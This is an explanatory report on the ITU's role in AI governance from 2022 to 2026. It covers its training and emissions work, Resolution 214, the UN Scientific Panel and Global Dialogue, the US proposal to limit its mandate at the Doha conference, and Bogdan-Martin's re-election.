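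The letter was friendly and praised the Global Dialogue for including civil society. It mainly argued that the ITU had spent two decades defending multistakeholder governance, in which such groups take part alongside governments and companies, and was now departing from it. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people affected by AI. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said more bluntly that the week of the summit had been spent listening to what industry means by "good". His organisation planned a "Not AI for Good" summit for the following week.

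One of the Commission's three focus areas is how much intervention responsible AI development needs, and from whom. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have a direct financial interest in the answer, so the case for independent members is strong on that subject. A body made up mostly of executives would be defensible if its only job were to collect promises of money and equipment, because executives can make those promises.

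The ITU does not seem to have answered the letter publicly or announced any new members, but it did change the Commission's website. An earlier version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page listed civil society among the groups that the Commission brings together. A later version drops that reference and promises further Commissioners with a wider range of "stakeholder perspectives". The edit made the description more accurate but did not meet the letter's first request. On the second request, both versions state that the Commission will "complement" the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, without specifying how the three will divide the work.

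### Skills, readiness and competitions

The ITU's AI work reaches developing countries mainly through training. The AI Skills Coalition, a partnership that offers courses, aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025. In its March 2026 report to the Council, the ITU did not say whether the coalition had reached that number, but it did report on smaller programmes. Japan paid for workshops in Asia and the Pacific that trained 253 people from 16 countries. A course on AI governance began in Geneva in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries, who drew up five-year plans for regulating and using AI in their own countries. School clubs to teach robotics and AI to pupils aged 10 to 18 were still being planned in March 2026 for Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire.

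The AI readiness framework is meant to show a country what it lacks before it spends money on AI. It covers six factors: open data, access to research, infrastructure, standards, an open-source developer community, and sandboxes for testing. For instance, a health ministry that wanted software to read X-rays might find that it had the computers but no local images to test the software on. The ITU has used case studies to work out how much weight to give each factor. But its report to the Council contains no finished country assessment, and a guide for turning assessments into action was still in preparation.

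Competitions get more attention at the summit. Start-ups pitch their products in the Innovation Factory, which runs all year. UN News (2025) described the Robotics for Good Youth Challenge, in which teams from underserved communities build robots for tasks such as disaster recovery and waste sorting. A contest can give a teenager a first experience of engineering or a founder a meeting with an investor. To show that the contests achieve more than this, the ITU would need to follow entrants for some years and report how many products came into use. One contest, on early warnings of natural disasters, also supports its finalists in trials in selected countries.

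The ITU holds the annual Global Symposium for Regulators, which in 2025 adopted guidelines on regulators' role as "digital ecosystem builders". The guidelines are advisory, so each country decides whether to act on them. The ITU also publishes guides to AI regulation and helps governments with national strategies.

A few projects produce tools that governments can use directly. One is a map of 33 countries that shows where people live beyond the reach of mobile disaster alerts. The ITU has been training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use it. Another, developed with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives farming advice to smallholders in Lesotho. Even for these projects, the ITU reports what it has built but not whether warnings reached more people or harvests improved.

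The whole programme has the same lack of measured results. In 2025 the ITU reviewed more than 100 of its AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or close. The criteria it listed were strategic priority, potential to grow, risk, funding and resources, but not measured results. Its *AI for Good Impact Report*, written with the consulting firm Deloitte, is about the impact of AI on society in general. Some of the courses may well be good, but the numbers of enrolments and countries don't measure their quality.

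### Counting the technology industry's emissions

The ITU has firmer numbers on the technology industry's climate impact. Each year it publishes *Greening Digital Companies* with the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental record. The fifth edition, *Greening Digital Companies 2026* (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2026), covers 200 large companies in telecommunications, IT services and electronics. The researchers rely on the figures that companies publish on emissions, energy use and climate targets, and take no measurements of their own. In 2026 they also looked at whether companies had plans to meet those targets.

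In 2024, the latest year with figures, the companies' operations and purchased energy caused 301 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, 1.2 per cent more than the year before, IT-Online reported. That is about 0.8 per cent of the world's energy-related emissions, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital companies emit 301m tonnes of carbon as AI drives energy surge*. The industry's value chain, which includes suppliers and the use of the products it sells, accounts for 76 per cent of its total footprint.

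Electricity use is harder to track because the total depends on which companies report. For 2022, the ITU's *Industry growth and rising energy demand put pressure on tech sector* (2024) gave 518 terawatt-hours from 148 companies. The next edition gave 581 terawatt-hours from 164 companies, and the latest gives 494 from 163. The 15 per cent fall is not evidence that companies used less electricity, because Amazon, which runs the world's largest cloud business, gave no electricity data for 2024, as The Standard's *AI boom is testing tech firms climate pledges* (2026) reported. Of the companies that reported, China Mobile used the most, at 63 terawatt-hours.

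The totals also do not separate AI's emissions from those of other computing. A data centre may both train language models and store photographs, and most companies publish one figure for everything. The 2025 edition comes closest, with a finding that the emissions of four companies focused on AI had risen by 150 per cent since 2020, as reported in Crisis Response Journal's *How digital innovation can align with a sustainable future*. AI probably explains much of that rise, but those companies' other cloud services also grew.

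On 16 November 2026 the ITU and Türkiye's presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched the Antalya AI Pledge. Its signatories commit to measurable steps, including using low-emission power for AI (ITU, 2026). *Greening Digital Companies* could help outsiders check whether signatory companies keep that promise, as long as those companies publish their electricity use.

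## The ITU in UN AI governance and the dispute over its mandate, 2022 to 2026

The ITU's AI standards, summits and training courses all fall under Resolution 214, a five-page decision that its Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest in October 2022. Four years later in Doha, governments made six proposals to rewrite it. By then the ITU was helping to run two UN bodies on AI that had not existed in 2022.

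### What Resolution 214 allows

Under Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), the ITU should continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies (ICTs) and foster networks on which people can use AI, both "within its mandate and core competencies". The Secretary-General is to concentrate on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. Software that predicts traffic for a 5G operator clearly fits these terms, as does help for a country whose connections are too slow for cloud services.

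Another, broader instruction is for the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, including through the AI for Good platform. The instruction covers crop forecasts and medical software as well as networks.

Resolution 214 does not contain the words "governance", "regulation", "ethics" or "safety". It therefore gives the ITU no explicit task in AI policy, but it does not forbid one either. The scope of the ITU's role depends largely on how broadly the phrase "AI related to telecommunications/ICTs" is read. Almost all AI runs on computers and networks, so a broad reading would cover almost all AI.

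American business wanted the narrow core. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, wrote in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that the text combined a US-Canadian proposal with a European one. USCIB, a business group that sent a representative to Bucharest, had been wary of adding AI to the ITU's programme because badly scoped policies "could stifle innovation". But many other ITU members were keen on the subject, so USCIB supported a text about using AI to make networks more efficient and widen access to them. It later thanked the US government for its advocacy.

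### From an advisory body to a scientific panel

In late 2023 Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group of the kind he had proposed in his 2020 roadmap. Its interim report argued for a central UN role in governing AI. According to the development news site Devex, the Biden administration responded with a paper discouraging the body's proposals. The ITU had no seat on the Advisory Body and contributed to the debate mainly through the inter-agency working group's white paper on AI governance.

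In 2024 the General Assembly also adopted its first two resolutions on AI. The United States led the first, in March, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. China led the second, on helping poorer countries gain access to AI, and the United States backed it, as Morning Star's *UN general assembly adopts Chinese resolution on equal access to AI* reported. The Plenipotentiary Conference sets the ITU's mandate, and the General Assembly cannot change it. But the ITU has since described its AI programme as guided by Resolution 214 and "amplified" by the two General Assembly resolutions. This lets it cite wider support when an activity does not fit easily with the 2022 text.

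In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital policy. They promised to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, as the Advisory Body had recommended. The dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings, which suited the ITU because it already held a large AI event in Geneva every summer.

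Governments needed most of another year to agree the details. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain who led the negotiations, sent out a fourth revised draft on 17 July 2025. They put it under a silence procedure, meaning the text would stand unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August.

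The resolution created a Scientific Panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The UN Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting that starts in Geneva in 2026 and moves to New York in 2027.

### What the joint secretariat does

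The ITU, UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office form a joint secretariat for both bodies, with support from Guterres's executive office. In its March 2026 report to its Council, the ITU said it had "an active role in the selection process" for the Scientific Panel but did not explain what that role was. It also drew on the inter-agency working group. After the selection, the secretariat worked with the Panel's co-chairs to set up working groups. The Panel first met online on 3 March, and the secretariat planned a meeting in Madrid for late April.

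The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the preparations for the Global Dialogue. Guterres invited governments, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN served as co-chairs. Consultations on the topics and programme took place online and in person, including at the AI Impact Summit in India, and anyone who could not attend could send written views through a website. The co-chairs planned to visit Geneva in April to meet diplomats and international organisations.

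The ITU has no vote and cannot appoint experts, change the Panel's findings or turn a point from the Global Dialogue into a rule. A secretariat still has some influence, because it can help decide which candidates are shortlisted and which subjects get a working group. The arrangement also poses a problem for the Panel's independence, because all three members of the secretariat have their own AI programmes or policies. If the Panel examined whether the UN's AI training works, it would rely for support on agencies that run the courses.

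The General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's 40 experts on 12 February 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Guterres called the approval a foundation for a shared scientific understanding of AI. Later that month, Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the United States opposed AI rules at the summit in India. The Panel has broad political backing, but not from the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Those companies hold much of the evidence on what the newest models can do, and the Panel has no power to demand it.

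The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The ITU had expected the Panel to present its first annual report there, four months after the Panel first met. That was enough time to collect existing research but hardly enough to commission new studies. Resolution 79/325 provides for a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, so the meeting could not impose new duties on governments or companies.

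It did give more people a hearing than a closed negotiation would have. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, described its part in the week's events in *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026), including a session on using gender-specific indicators in AI governance. Because the Global Dialogue took place in the same week as the WSIS Forum and the AI for Good summit, a small delegation could attend all three in one trip, but it could not cover every session.

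### Dividing the work with UNESCO

The ITU works mainly on networks and technical standards, while UNESCO works mainly on ethics, education and culture. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which is much closer to a statement of policy than anything the ITU has produced on the subject.

The division is older than either agency's AI work. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, by an adviser to the UN's latest review of that process, explains that the original summit, held in 2003 and 2005, agreed on 18 areas for policy and development, called action lines, instead of creating new institutions. The ITU leads on infrastructure and cybersecurity, for example, and UNESCO on access to knowledge, the media and ethics. Resolution 214 acknowledges other agencies' roles, such as that of the World Health Organization in digital health.

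AI is hard to divide in this way. Officials who want software to detect welfare fraud, for example, need technical help to measure how often it wrongly accuses people and ethical advice on how many wrong accusations are acceptable. The ITU and UNESCO also both train officials, and each has its own tool for assessing a country's readiness for AI. UNESCO's covers law, education and the economy, but both tools cover infrastructure, so a ministry that used both would have to supply some of the same information twice.

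The WSIS+20 review, which the General Assembly completed in December 2025, may help with this. Its resolution, 80/173, tasked the inter-agency working group with mapping the UN's programmes for building AI skills and institutions, and called for AI fellowships and research programmes. A map would show ministries which agency offers what, and it might show the agencies where they duplicate each other. But the working group cannot make any agency close a course, and the two agencies that lead it have their own courses to protect.

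### The American proposal to narrow the mandate

The United States submitted one of the six proposals on Resolution 214. The ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) shows that it was posted on 25 October, about two weeks before the Doha conference opened on 9 November 2026. According to Rutkowski in CircleID, it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski opposes the proposal, so his summary may be slanted against it. He described the other five proposals as modest. They came from African, European and Arab regional groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam.

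The name change followed instructions from Washington. President Trump had tried to rebrand the technology, and in September 2026 the State Department told diplomats in its international organizations bureau to use the new term in all communications, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). An executive order of 29 September extended the instruction to federal agencies but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

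In official American usage, "super intelligence" means all AI, including the simplest software, but most researchers use the term for a machine far more capable than any person. If the Doha conference had adopted it, many readers would have thought a resolution about phone networks and training courses was about hypothetical machines. The ITU's vocabulary would also have differed from that of the General Assembly, whose resolutions the ITU cites.

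The prohibition would have mattered more, because it could have forced the ITU to leave the secretariat of the Global Dialogue, whose full name includes the words "AI Governance". It would also have threatened the ITU's course on AI governance and its guides to regulation. The effect on standards is harder to predict. A format for an AI agent's identity, for example, is technical, but it also helps a regulator find out who is responsible for the agent's actions.

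American officials had argued for a limited ITU for some time. Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) attributed that position in February to Arielle Roth, the head of the US agency for telecommunications policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. According to *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* (Kim, 2026), a Korean newspaper article by a former senior ITU official, the American delegate in Doha opposed a larger role for the ITU in regulating and controlling AI.

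In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States asked members not to change the ITU's treaties, the constitution and convention, arguing that the current text had enough "clarity, completeness, and flexibility". It was easier to set limits on the ITU's mandate in a resolution, because countries do not have to ratify changes to one.

The EU and the Internet Society shared part of the American concern. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) called for the ITU to keep to its mandate and not duplicate other organisations' work. But the EU also supported the ITU's work with other agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric" AI and cited the AI for Good summits as an example. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) opposed extending the ITU's mandate into areas that multistakeholder organisations already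 manage. It focused mainly on the internet, where engineers and companies have run their own bodies for decades. The argument is weaker for AI, which has fewer such bodies.

Kim thought the central choice was whether the ITU should work on AI standards and training related to telecommunications or on broad AI policy. She warned that overlap with other organisations would scatter money and responsibility, but thought it would be wrong to neglect the gap between rich and poor countries. She pointed to a joint Saudi and Nigerian proposal for cooperation as a sign of demand.

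Her distinction is a better guide than a ban. The ITU has no particular competence to decide how governments should regulate language models, and a firmer limit on that work would be reasonable. But many of its members have few officials who know the subject, and a ban would stop the ITU from helping them draft an AI policy even when they asked. That help would also make them better-informed customers of the companies that sell them AI systems.

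### What the Doha conference agreed

The conference closed on 27 November. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions. Governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of systems from different makers to work together) and to build technical expertise in developing countries.

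Both commitments are compatible with the 2022 text, and probably with the US proposal, since neither commitment requires work on regulation or ethics. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November but restricted them to authorised users, so there is no public record of what happened to the US proposal. The ITU's closing announcement also left out how members had settled their disagreements over the internet.

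ITU members generally adopt resolutions by consensus, and if they cannot agree on a change, the old text remains in force. The United States was therefore well placed to block new tasks for the ITU, but not to impose a ban that others did not want. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would continue in either case, because they belong to the General Assembly.

### Bogdan-Martin's second term

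On 12 November, in the first week of the conference, member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General. She was the United States' candidate, ran unopposed and received 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In 2022 she had beaten Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25. She is the second American in the post, as Broadband Breakfast's *Global Cooperation Needed to Manage Space Resources, Says ITU Chief* stated, though Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, called her the first. Gerald Gross held the post in the early 1960s.

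Washington backed the head of the ITU even though it wanted to cut the agency's AI work. The ITU's older work on satellites and radio spectrum explains much of this, since a government can want the agency to be strong in that field while limiting its role in AI. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, pointed out that the United States also won seats on the Council and on the Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the spectrum treaty and handles disputes over satellites and airwaves. The Board's decisions affect billions of dollars of commercial and military equipment.

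Alexander, a former US official, praised Bogdan-Martin for making the ITU more transparent, raising billions of dollars in pledges for internet access, and producing a budget surplus, partly by using AI for translation. She also noted that the elections left Africa without a place in the top leadership. Nele Leosk of Estonia defeated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe in the election for director of the Development Bureau, which serves many of the countries that most need training in AI.

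Kim, who worked at the ITU until 2025, was less impressed with its management. Britain's National Audit Office, the ITU's external auditor, approved its 2025 accounts but found that it applied its internal rules inconsistently and had only weak links between its goals, its spending and its reported results. UN inspectors found that by January 2026 the ITU had carried out 40.3 per cent of the recommendations it had accepted from them, the lowest rate among 28 organisations, which averaged 81.2 per cent. Because these findings come from outside examiners, they deserve more weight than either writer's general judgment about transparency.

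In Doha, Australia proposed closer Council supervision of AI for Good, more openness about the programme and a sounder financial basis for it. Kim wanted the ITU to report to the Council on how such high-profile projects serve its core mission, what they cost and what they achieve. The ITU's entire draft budget for 2028 to 2031 was 646.4 million Swiss francs, so any extra work on AI would have to compete for money with its work on spectrum, standards and internet access.
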